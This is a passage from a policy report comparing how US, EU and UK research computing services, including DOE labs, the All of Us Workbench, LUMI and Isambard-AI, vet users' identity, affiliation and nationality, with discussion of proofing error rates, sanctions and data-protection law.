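No refusal rate seems to be public, either from the laboratories or from an official audit. Berkeley Lab says only that the department can refuse access and is more likely to refuse people with ties to sensitive countries. The department's tracking database lists "Denied" as a possible outcome of a request, so the department could probably count refusals. Without that count, outsiders can't tell whether the reviews stop many risky applicants or mostly delay harmless ones. Even a count would leave out people who gave up or never applied.

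There are no published figures for staff effort either, in hours or in money. At Berkeley Lab, the foreign access office enters each request in the database and the local counterintelligence office approves it. The lab's *Hosting Foreign National Assignees, Users and Visitors* (2025) adds monthly audits and limits each scientific host to ten foreign users at a time. But those limits apply to people on site, so they are poor evidence of how much staff time or money a remote account requires.

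From late 2017 to December 2019, the department exempted universities doing fundamental research from the order, provided that their foreign researchers didn't access its facilities, according to Berkeley Lab's *Background and Description of the Issue*. It then revoked the exemption. More recently, at a Senate hearing, Anna Puglisi of the Hoover Institution proposed a "pre-check" for researchers who follow clear security standards, MeriTalk reported. For supercomputer users, a simple version would be a single approval that all three laboratories accept.

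### The argument in Congress

In January 2026 eleven Republican senators urged the department to bar Chinese nationals from all its laboratories. In Office of Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton, Senators to Wright* (2026), they argue that the number of applicants exceeds the department's capacity to vet them, that China hides its researchers' official ties, and that it can put pressure on people who have none. Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee followed with a second letter on June 23. The two letters give these figures for Chinese nationals:

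| Figure | What it counts | Physical or remote access |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,900 in fiscal 2025 | Short-term visits | Presumably physical |
| About 1,300 in fiscal 2025 | Long-term research assignments | Not specified |
| About 2,100 in fiscal 2025 | Employment | Not specified |
| More than 5,000 in fiscal 2025 | Times that Chinese nationals accessed user facilities | Both, with no breakdown |
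| About 3,200 in fiscal 2024 | People approved for access to sites, information or technology, without green-card holders | No breakdown |

Only the figure of more than 5,000 explicitly includes remote use of the facilities. It counts occasions, so one person may be counted many times, and it also covers laboratory facilities that aren't computers, such as X-ray sources. It may overlap with the other categories, so the rows should not be added together. The number of Chinese nationals with supercomputer accounts is not public.

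The June letter (Office of Senator Lee, 2026) treats remote access as a separate problem. It says the department found that thousands of users work remotely "with limited oversight", and asks what the department is doing to reduce such access by Chinese nationals. There is no sign of a public reply to that question.

The senators' preferred remedy is the U.S. Senate's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (2025), or GATE Act. It would bar nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from the premises, information and technology of all the department's national laboratories, and end existing approvals. It exempts green-card holders. The Secretary of Energy could waive the ban for an individual after consulting the department's intelligence chief and a senior FBI official, and would have to notify Congress within 30 days.

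The bill isn't law. Democrats on the Senate energy committee were blocking it in June, according to *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* (Office of Senator Mike Lee, 2026). Representative Pat Harrigan introduced a House version on August 13, and *GATE Act of 2026* (LegiScan, 2026) lists it as referred to the House science committee.

The Senate bill doesn't mention computing accounts, but a supercomputer is part of a laboratory's technology, so the ban would probably cover remote users. A Chinese chemistry student in Illinois would then lose her Argonne account. Waivers would help few students like her. If the department received 1,000 requests a year, the secretary would have to rule on about four every working day.

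The department argued for individual review before the House Select Committee on China in July. In *Protecting American Innovation*, Ison (2026), a senior official in the department's science office, called for concentrating controls where the risk is highest and warned that "undifferentiated, blanket prohibitions" could harm American science. Ison pointed to the three nuclear weapons laboratories, where Congress has already barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from non-public areas. The department revoked the access of everyone affected there except three people with waivers. Ison also acknowledged the committee's criticisms and said the department was reviewing how it vets people.

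The senators are probably right that vetting is under strain, since Berkeley Lab's reviews take almost the full 60 days and applicants can't speed them up. They are also right that a records check can't find a tie that no agency knows about. But much of their case concerns Chinese scientists who work beside Americans and learn from them. A remote user who runs chemistry jobs has far less opportunity to learn this way, so the argument for a ban is weaker for remote accounts than for visits.

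The GATE Act would also miss some people the existing checks cover, because it tests nationality. These include the Italian scholar, whom the departmental order covers, and the American professor, whom Argonne's certification covers.

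## Individual identity checks in the All of Us health research cloud

The All of Us Researcher Workbench, a cloud workspace funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), checks the identity of every researcher, including Americans. At the Energy Department's laboratories, by comparison, document checks fall mainly on foreign users. The Workbench also requires an agreement with the researcher's institution. Company researchers can register on the same terms as academics, which is rare among research services.

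The Workbench has strict identity checks because All of Us collects health records, survey answers and genetic samples from volunteers across the United States. HHS OIG's *The National Institutes of Health Needs to Improve the Cybersecurity* (2025), an audit by the health department's inspector general, reports that more than 746,000 people had completed the first steps to contribute by May 2025. Vanderbilt University Medical Center runs the data centre under an NIH award.

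### From agreement to data

Suppose the Turkish doctoral student wants to study how patients react to a drug. All of Us Research Program's *How to Register* and the programme's list of frequently asked questions set out the steps, with time estimates for some of them:

1. An official who can sign contracts for her university signs a Data Use and Registration Agreement and lists the university's email domains.
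2. She registers with her university email address and creates a separate account for the Workbench.
3. She turns on two-step login (5 to 10 minutes).
4. She proves her identity through Login.gov, the government's login service, or ID.me, a private company (10 to 20 minutes).
5. She completes online training in research ethics and data security (30 to 90 minutes).
6. She signs a code of conduct that forbids her to re-identify participants (5 to 10 minutes).
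7. She can then use the Registered Tier, which holds health records and surveys. Genetic data are in the Controlled Tier, which requires further training and her university's permission.

Steps three to six, which the researcher completes herself, take between 50 minutes and a little over two hours. The university's agreement can take from a week to a year, so if her university hasn't signed one, she will wait far longer for the agreement than for the identity check.

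The university vouches for a researcher's affiliation, and Login.gov or ID.me verifies her identity. The only evidence of affiliation is an email domain, which can be out of date, as at ACCESS. All of Us partly makes up for this by sending each university a monthly report of its active researchers, their email addresses and the projects they have created. The university's contact can ask the programme to remove anyone who shouldn't be on the list.

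At the yearly renewal, researchers confirm their affiliation, repeat part of the training and sign the code again, but All of Us Research Program's *What is included in the All of Us Responsible Conduct of Research* lists no new identity check. This is sensible because a researcher's affiliation is much more likely to change than her identity. All of Us Research Program's *ID Verification via ID.me* recommends a personal email address for the ID.me account, so that researchers keep their proof of identity when they change jobs.

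All of Us never receives a researcher's passport details. A health department system sends the programme only confirmation that the researcher has passed the identity check, which limits the damage if someone breaks into the Workbench. But the programme therefore can't compare the name on the passport with the name on the account, and it is unclear whether the health department's system does so. If it doesn't, a person could pass the check with their own passport and still hold an account in another name.

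### How remote identity proofing works

In most remote checks, the applicant photographs an identity document, and software reads the details and checks for signs of forgery. She then takes a selfie, which the software compares with the photograph on the document. A "liveness" test looks for evidence that the camera is pointing at a real person, not a picture or a mask. Finally, the service may compare her details with outside records, such as those linked to a Social Security number.

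The route through the Workbench's check depends on her papers:

| | Login.gov | ID.me with a US document | ID.me with a foreign passport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | US residents with a US identity document and a Social Security number | People with a US licence, state ID or passport | Anyone without a US identity document |
| Documents | Photographs of the US document | Photographs of the US document | Passport, plus a document that confirms an address |
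| Face comparison | Not among the listed requirements | Selfie | Video call |
| US record number | Social Security number | Social Security number | None, if she has never had one |

Nationality alone doesn't decide the route. A Turkish student with an Illinois driving licence and a Social Security number from a teaching job can use Login.gov like her American classmates. In her first weeks in the country, she probably doesn't have either yet and must use her passport.

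All of Us Research Program's *Identity Verification* tells people without US documents to select "I don't live in the United States" even if they do, and to enter a foreign address with which they have been associated. ID.me doesn't otherwise offer them the passport option. The resulting record may name a student correctly but misstate where she lives. That does little harm here, but under a rule based on location, like the 2024 cloud proposal, the same record would put her in the wrong category.

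She may also have to disconnect from her university's VPN, because it can block the ID.me page, according to the All of Us Research Program's *Troubleshooting*. Still, the passport route gives foreign collaborators a means of access they lacked in 2021.

### How often the checks reject genuine people

The best public measurements come from a study for the General Services Administration (GSA), the US agency that runs Login.gov. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) tested five commercial products on 3,991 people between August 2023 and April 2024. Participants used their own phones to photograph an identity card and take a selfie, repeating this for each product in random order. The study counted every rejection of a genuine person, whether the cause was a blurred photograph, the document check,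 the face comparison or the liveness test.

To separate real differences between groups from chance, the researchers resampled the participants 1,000 times and recorded how far group rates strayed. This gave each product a margin around its average. They called a product inequitable if any group fell outside the margin. The products have code names, and the fourth column applies each average to the class of 200 from the earlier example:

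| Product | Genuine people rejected | Margin (percentage points) | Rejections in a class of 200 | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 4.5 | 21 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 7.9 | 29 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 4.9 | 29 | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 5.5 | 32 | Black participants and those with the darkest skin, rejected more often |
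| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 8.2 | 106 | None |

No product showed a difference by age or gender outside its margin. But the margins are wide, partly because the group with the darkest skin had only 576 participants. Three other products came close to the upper limit for that group. "Equitable" here means the study didn't detect a difference, which is weaker than showing there is none.

NIST's current guidelines are stricter about such gaps. They allow no group's error rate to be more than 25% worse than the overall rate, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software. The study's margin would allow a group's rejection rate to be 43% above Marmot's average. NIST also requires face comparison to reject fewer than 5% of genuine people and accept at most one impostor in 10,000. These limits apply only to the face comparison, so a product could meet them and still reject one person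 in ten because of bad photographs or unreadable cards.

The study has several limits that matter for universities:

- It left out people who gave up partway, so the true failure rates may be higher.
- Participants didn't learn whether they had passed. Real applicants can often try again or join a video call, so fewer of them would be shut out for good.
- Recruitment aimed to cover identity cards from US states and territories, so the results say little about foreign passports.
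- It didn't measure how often the products accept a forgery.

The last gap matters most for security, because a product that rejects many honest students may still be bad at catching dishonest ones.

The results may not describe the Workbench's own check either. Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reports that a GSA privacy document listed six suppliers for the study, and ID.me wasn't among them. There seems to be no newer public test of the complete process at this scale.

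The study also didn't examine disability, comparing people only by age, gender, race and skin tone. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), a study of blind and low-vision people, found little earlier research on identity checks in government services. It warns that replacing remote checks with office visits, without an accessible online alternative, shuts out many disabled people. A computing centre that checks identity through a phone camera would therefore need a fallback that doesn't depend on sight or travel.

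### What a check costs

All of Us doesn't appear to publish what it pays for each check. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) puts the one-time cost of services such as Stripe Identity or ORCID at under $2 per user. ORCID doesn't inspect passports, so the figure is useful only for commercial services like Stripe's.

At $2 each, checking the class of 200 would cost $400. Even with the best product in the GSA study, about 21 students would fail at first and need help. If helping each one took half an hour of staff time at $40 an hour, that would add $420, more than the checks themselves. A small college might also fall short of the minimum volume required for the $2 price.

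### NIH's limits on countries of concern

Since April 4, 2025, NIH has barred institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access data repositories, under its *Implementation Update* (2025). NIH tied the ban to a Justice Department rule on sensitive American data, but the ban is stricter than the rule. The Justice Department had said that a US researcher could still share data with a colleague in one of these countries if no sale or similar commercial deal was involved, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*.

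Three separate controls now affect who can use the Workbench:

| Control | What it tests | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| NIH's ban | Where the institution is | NIH and the data centre |
| Block on connections from the six countries | Where the user is | The data centre's systems |
| Justice Department rule on "covered persons" | Mainly residence, employer and ownership | The user's institution |

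For the third control, the All of Us Research Program's *All of Us Data and Research Center Policy on Sensitive U.S. Data* (2025) makes each institution responsible for keeping covered persons away from the data, and an institution that fails can lose access or face legal action. The programme has an outside firm check the student's passport but leaves the harder questions about her background to her university.

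None of the three is a simple nationality test. A Chinese citizen at Oxford could qualify, while a British professor at the University of Hong Kong could not. A Chinese student in Illinois can use the Workbench on campus but not while home in China for the winter. This is roughly compatible with the aim, stated in the All of Us Research Program's *Data Access Framework*, of access regardless of country of origin.

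The Italian scholar on leave from Beihang is again the difficult case. He passes the first control because of his host's email domain and the second because of his location. The third control may not stop him either, because the Justice Department's rule generally treats anyone in the United States as a US person. Neither his passport nor a matching selfie would show that Beihang still employs him.

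In *New NIH external identity restrictions for NIH controlled access data*, Cerrato announced that users of Terra, another cloud platform for NIH data, could no longer link an NIH identity to an account with a free email address such as Gmail.

### What verified users could still do

Every outside researcher had to pass an identity check by March 2024, when the inspector general's auditors visited the data centre, but the auditors found two gaps that such a check can't close. Programme rules forbade researchers to download detailed data about participants, but the system let anyone who tried continue after seeing a warning and ticking a box. The data centre said its software couldn't identify which kind of data a user was downloading. The centre's own staff needed approval to connect from abroad, but they could log in without it and keep working after a warning that gave them 24 hours to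 supply the paperwork.

The auditors tested whether these things were possible, not whether anyone had done them. NIH accepted all five audit recommendations, and HHS OIG closed them as implemented in April 2026. Downloads may still be possible, because the recommendation on them allowed a "compensating control" instead of a block, and NIH had argued that researchers need to download their results to publish them.

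The programme oversees research mainly through public disclosure and doesn't review each project in advance. It publishes every researcher's name, institution and project description, and anyone who objects to a project can ask a board to review it. The board can demand changes or recommend closing the account. This disclosure depends on accurate names, so the programme has a good reason to check identity that most computing centres don't have.

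### Use in general computing

The theft of a medical record cannot be undone, and the volunteers who supplied the records had no say in which researchers would read them. That justifies temporarily turning away some honest applicants. The same rejection rate is much harder to defend for a chemistry simulation on a campus cluster, which usually puts no third party's secrets at risk. If the National Research Platform reached its hoped-for million students a year, even the best product in the GSA study would reject about 105,000 of them at the first attempt.

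Sensitive projects on general-purpose machines are a closer match to All of Us. A cluster that hosts patient data could require the full check only for the people on that project. ID.me's passport route could also be a fallback for users whose universities can't send an assurance level, such as a visiting collaborator or a student at a small college.

The monthly report is the check best suited to other research compute programs. It requires no passport, selfie or new campus software, and the university can say whether the people listed still work or study there. ACCESS could send a similar list to every US institution with active users. If someone at the university read it, the list would help find people who had moved abroad but kept an Illinois address.

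## European and British public supercomputers

The EU and participating countries buy and share supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. One of these is LUMI, the Finnish supercomputer whose operators struggled to get assurance levels from universities. In April 2026 EuroHPC opened a common access point for its machines, where users, including academics, prove their identity with a passport or a national electronic ID. Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) uses the same login service, MyAccessID, but relies mostly on universities and project leaders to vouch for users.

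### Who may lead a project and who may join

EuroHPC paid half the cost of LUMI and allocates half its time, while 11 countries share the rest in proportion to what they invested, according to *Getting Access to LUMI* (2026). Belgium's share is about 7.4%. Each country sets its own access policy, so who may lead a LUMI project depends partly on whose time the project uses.

For its own half, EuroHPC bases eligibility on where the applicant's organisation is located. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* states that researchers from academia, public authorities and industry in EU member states can apply, and EuroHPC's calls usually extend this to countries associated with EU research programmes, such as Turkey. The chemist in Ankara, who could join an ACCESS project only after a review, could therefore lead a project on LUMI under a call with the usual terms.

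AIRR consists of Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at Cambridge. Its Gateway route is open to UK-based researchers from universities, companies and other organisations, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* by UKRI, the UK's main public research funder.

| | LUMI, EuroHPC's share | Isambard-AI, through AIRR |
|---|---|---|
| Who may lead | A researcher at an eligible organisation; some calls require an employment contract that outlasts the allocation | A UK-based researcher, under the Gateway route |
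| Who may join | People the PI adds, using an email address from their organisation | People the project lead adds or invites |
| Place | Organisation in the EU or, in most calls, an associated country | Project carried out in the UK and intended to benefit it |
| Companies | A separate application track for industry | Gateway, except for fundamental research; Rapid Access for smaller UK firms |

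Hosting centres may add their own restrictions to these rules, according to Cineca's *EuroHPC Projects*. It is less clear whether a British project could add the chemist in Ankara. The project must take place in the UK, but that doesn't necessarily exclude a co-author who logs in from abroad.

Whether a user is a company affects publication and subsidy rules more than identity checks. LUMI (2026) requires users to publish their results unless a contract exempts them, as it might for commercial work. British applicants answer questions about their subsidy history, because free computing can count as state support for a business. UKRI (2025) also reserves fundamental research for research organisations.

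The British awards are far too small to train a frontier model. A Gateway project gets up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, enough to run fewer than five GPUs continuously. At an H100's speed and the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, that is about 1.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, or about 1/7,000 of the reporting threshold in the 2023 US order. The company route described by UKRI (2025) allows twice as much.

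### MyAccessID and the level LUMI wanted

GÉANT, the association of Europe's national research networks, runs MyAccessID. The service sits between universities and computing centres, much as CILogon does in the US, and gives each person one lasting identifier that works across all connected services. Users can link several logins to this identifier. MyAccessID UK, which explains the service to British institutions, says that MyAccessID handles authentication and leaves authorisation to others.

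Besides LUMI and Isambard-AI, the service connects to the Portuguese machine Deucalion and to login systems at the Jülich centre in Germany and the Swiss national centre CSCS, according to a list from eduGAIN. Each machine's operator chooses the assurance level.

LUMI has the clearest written requirement. Puhuri is the Nordic system that manages most LUMI projects outside Finland's share. Its *Requirements for IdPs integrated through eduGAIN* asks universities to send a REFEDS identity assurance level of medium or high for each user.

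Enforcing this went badly at first. LUMI's partners set a deadline of March 1, 2023 and showed warnings to users whose universities sent no level. According to Adomeit's slides, one university had configured the wrong values, and a user at another reported logging in as somebody else because the university was sending duplicate identifiers. The partners postponed the deadline. Adomeit concluded that threatening users with loss of access was too harsh, and the threat did fall on researchers who had no control over their university's login server.

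It is unclear how strictly LUMI enforces the identity assurance level today. Puhuri states that only users with medium or high assurance may enter, but adds on the same page that the field carrying the level "will become mandatory", which suggests it is still optional. LUMI's 2026 terms also require the PI to ensure that the identity of everyone on the project has been vetted. A PI could do this by asking each member's university, though few PIs will know what to ask for.

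A user whose university can't supply the level has several ways round it:

- **National electronic ID.** Puhuri's *MyAccessID account registration* lets people use a government login from a participating European country.
- **eduID Sweden.** Anyone can open an account there and raise its level with a Swedish or EU identity, or with Freja eID, a commercial service that covers most countries.
- **Extra vetting by the university.** WAYF's *Accessing LUMI will require secure identities from institutions* told Danish universities that they need to vet only the people who want to use LUMI. At AAU, Aalborg University, a user signs in with the Danish national ID, and the university matches the national number to its own record and raises her level.

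The Danish method keeps the university in charge and takes little work, since it doesn't affect thousands of other accounts. It is harder for foreigners, because a visitor without a Danish ID has to contact a support office. The chemist in Ankara would probably need Freja eID.

Finland's own national machine, Roihu, combines the methods more neatly. CSC, the state-owned centre that also hosts LUMI, checks a user's identity itself only where the university's check is missing or too weak. CSC's *Strong identification* requires medium assurance, which most users from Finnish universities already have. CSC warns that visitor and online-course accounts may fall short, but their holders can scan a passport with a phone app or use a Finnish bank login.

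### The platform that asks for a passport

The EuroHPC Federation Platform lets users manage projects on several machines, including LUMI, through one account. It started with new projects and allocations, according to EuroHPC JU's *First release of the EuroHPC Federation Platform* (2026).

The EuroHPC Federation Platform uses MyAccessID but doesn't rely on universities for identity proofing. Öster (2025), in *The EuroHPC Federation Platform (and link with EOSC AAI)*, promised every user a strong identity through a biometric passport check or a national electronic ID. IT4Innovations, the Czech centre that runs the Karolina supercomputer, says in *EFP Account* that people joining the platform must verify themselves with a passport. The instruction is the same for long-serving academics and start-up employees.

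This is a direct check, because GÉANT or its contractor would be responsible for detecting a forged passport. The design is partly meant to cover companies, whose engineers may have no university to vouch for them. *MyEFP* (Lanzanova, 2026) lists support for people without an institutional login among the platform's features.

But a centre can also connect to MyAccessID without the platform, as Lanzanova notes, so a MyAccessID login doesn't prove that anyone has seen the user's passport. A preview version of LUMI's user guide still recommends the university login and describes passport vetting as currently unavailable. This guidance may be out of date or apply only to the older access route.

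### How Isambard-AI admits a user

A new user needs a place on an award or an invitation from the project lead, according to *Setup*, from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which runs the machine. The user then signs in through MyAccessID with the exact email address that received the invitation. An invitation sent to an alias of that address won't work, and the user can't forward an invitation to another address.

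Under the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, each user enters into a contract on behalf of their institution and guarantees that they have the authority to do so. A doctoral student rarely has that authority. Argonne requires the university itself to sign an agreement before admitting its users, which gives the laboratory a much firmer claim if something goes wrong.

A few British universities have little or no support for MyAccessID. BriCS tells users there to try their IT department first, then ask their project lead to request an "IDP of last resort" account, a login that Bristol provides through Amazon. BriCS's *AWS IdP of Last Resort Accounts* says the account will be ready within three working days and must use the invited email address. The project lead is best placed to know who is behind that address.

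Isambard-AI's designers call strong identity vetting a core principle, but there seems to be no published minimum REFEDS level for its users, so they are probably exempt from identity proofing.

| Entrance | Who establishes identity | Type of arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| LUMI, university login | The university, to REFEDS medium | Delegated verification, if LUMI enforces the level |
| Roihu | The university, or CSC's passport contractor if the level is too low | Delegated verification with a direct fallback |
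| EuroHPC platform | GÉANT's contractors, or a national electronic ID | Direct check |
| Isambard-AI, university login | The university, to no published level | Probably exemption |
| Isambard-AI, fallback account | Apparently the project lead, by inviting an email address | Probably exemption |

Exempt users can still be traced. According to MyAccessID UK, computing centres keep logs and can block an account or refer misuse to the user's home institution. This works well for a Bristol student but less well for someone on a fallback account, because that person's university has no login record to consult.

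### Sanctions and export controls

LUMI relies on its users to declare any link to a sanctioned organisation. In February 2026 it attached declarations to its terms and required every existing user to accept them by April 12 or lose access.

LUMI (2026) has both Finnish and foreign users declare that they are on no sanctions list, have no affiliation with organisations operating in sanctioned countries, and won't use the machine from such a country or send results there. The PI must ensure that no project member is on a sanctions list. If LUMI suspects a breach, it must report it to the export control unit of Finland's foreign ministry.

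The wording on affiliation is very broad. LUMI doesn't define a country "subject to sanctions", although it calls the measures against Russia the most important. The EU has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, so a literal reading could exclude everyone employed by a Chinese university and the staff of any European company with an office in China. LUMI probably doesn't intend that, but a user who wants to answer honestly has to guess or write to the helpdesk.

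US export restrictions also apply by contract at LUMI in Finland, because its American suppliers made compliance a condition of sale and LUMI passes that condition on to its users. The US Entity List could therefore affect the Italian scholar on leave from Beihang when he seeks access to a European machine, even if no EU sanction covers his employer.

Other centres put more weight on location. In 2022 CSC blocked connections from Russian and Belarusian internet addresses regardless of the user's nationality, and it has since strengthened its network monitoring. Sweden's national computing organisation allows people to use services that may fall under export controls only while they are in the EU or one of a list of other countries (NAISS, 2026). A student who flies home to a country outside that area has to stop using them until she returns, whatever passport she holds. VPNs weaken all these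 restrictions, though LUMI's terms forbid technical workarounds.

Britain puts more of this work on the project. UKRI expects due diligence on British and international collaborators under its "trusted research" principles.

### The Academic Technology Approval Scheme

The UK also vets some foreign researchers before they arrive. The Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) requires certain students and researchers to have a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa. It covers postgraduate study and research in subjects that could help someone develop advanced military technology or weapons of mass destruction. Citizens of EU countries, the United States and several other allied states are exempt.

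ATAS clears a person for a course or a research post, but it doesn't govern access to computers. If the Turkish doctoral student moved to Bristol to continue her chemistry research, she would probably need a certificate for that research, but she wouldn't need a second one to run its simulations on Isambard-AI. If a Bristol project added the chemist in Ankara as a remote user, ATAS wouldn't apply to him because he needs no British visa, so he could run the same jobs as the student without any government check.

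ATAS exemptions depend on nationality, so the Italian scholar and the American professor with a second post at Beihang could both take up research posts in Bristol without a certificate. A computing centre that treated ATAS as its security check would miss both, as well as every remote user. The certificate is still useful evidence about the people who hold one. The university that sponsors the visa has a copy, but a MyAccessID login has no field for it.

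### Passports and nationality under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in similar form after leaving the EU, lets an organisation collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. A centre can still check passports, but it has to explain why it needs them and why a less intrusive method wouldn't do.

Data protection law treats the nationality recorded in a passport check as ordinary personal data, but it specially protects biometric data used to identify someone, as it does data about ethnic origin and health. GÉANT's *MyAccessID Privacy Notice* (2026) therefore bases most processing on the contract with the user, but bases the face comparison on explicit consent.

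This consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if refusing means losing access to a supercomputer that someone's doctorate depends on. The national electronic ID gives many Europeans a real alternative. A Turkish or Chinese researcher may not have one, so consent is weakest as a legal basis for the foreign users who most often have to rely on it. An appointment with a person who inspects the passport would solve the problem, but it would take staff time.

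A university's confirmation greatly reduces what the central service holds:

| | University sends an assurance level | User passes the passport check |
|---|---|---|
| Central record | Name, email address, affiliation, organisation, identifier and level | The same kinds of account data, plus birth date, sex, nationality, issuing country and document dates |
| Face images | None | Contractors process them; none stay in the MyAccessID profile |
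| Repeat check | According to the university's own rules | After two years |

GÉANT also limits the damage by deleting the full verification response within four hours and keeping neither the contents of the passport chip nor the face data. It keeps a code computed from the issuing country and passport number, which could reveal that two accounts used the same document. This code is still personal data, and passport numbers are short enough that a thief could probably recover them by trying every combination, unless GÉANT includes a secret value in the computation.

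The computing centre itself has little need for users' passport details or nationality. LUMI (2021) includes neither in the data it lists for its own records, which include names, contact details, affiliations and job titles. Its sanctions declarations depend on sanctions lists, employers and location, so knowing users' nationality would seldom help LUMI apply them. However, LUMI warns that some software licences restrict users by nationality, which would justify asking the people who want that software for their nationality.

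Even when a platform delegates identity checks, the university still holds the passport data it collected at admission or hiring, as it would if LUMI didn't exist. If GÉANT also checks the person, it creates a second record of her nationality and birth date. A GÉANT check is easy to justify for a start-up engineer, who has no university record to rely on. For a professor whose university already sends the REFEDS medium assurance level, EuroHPC would have to show what the second check adds. The most likely answer is that too few universities send an assurance level for the platform to depend on it.
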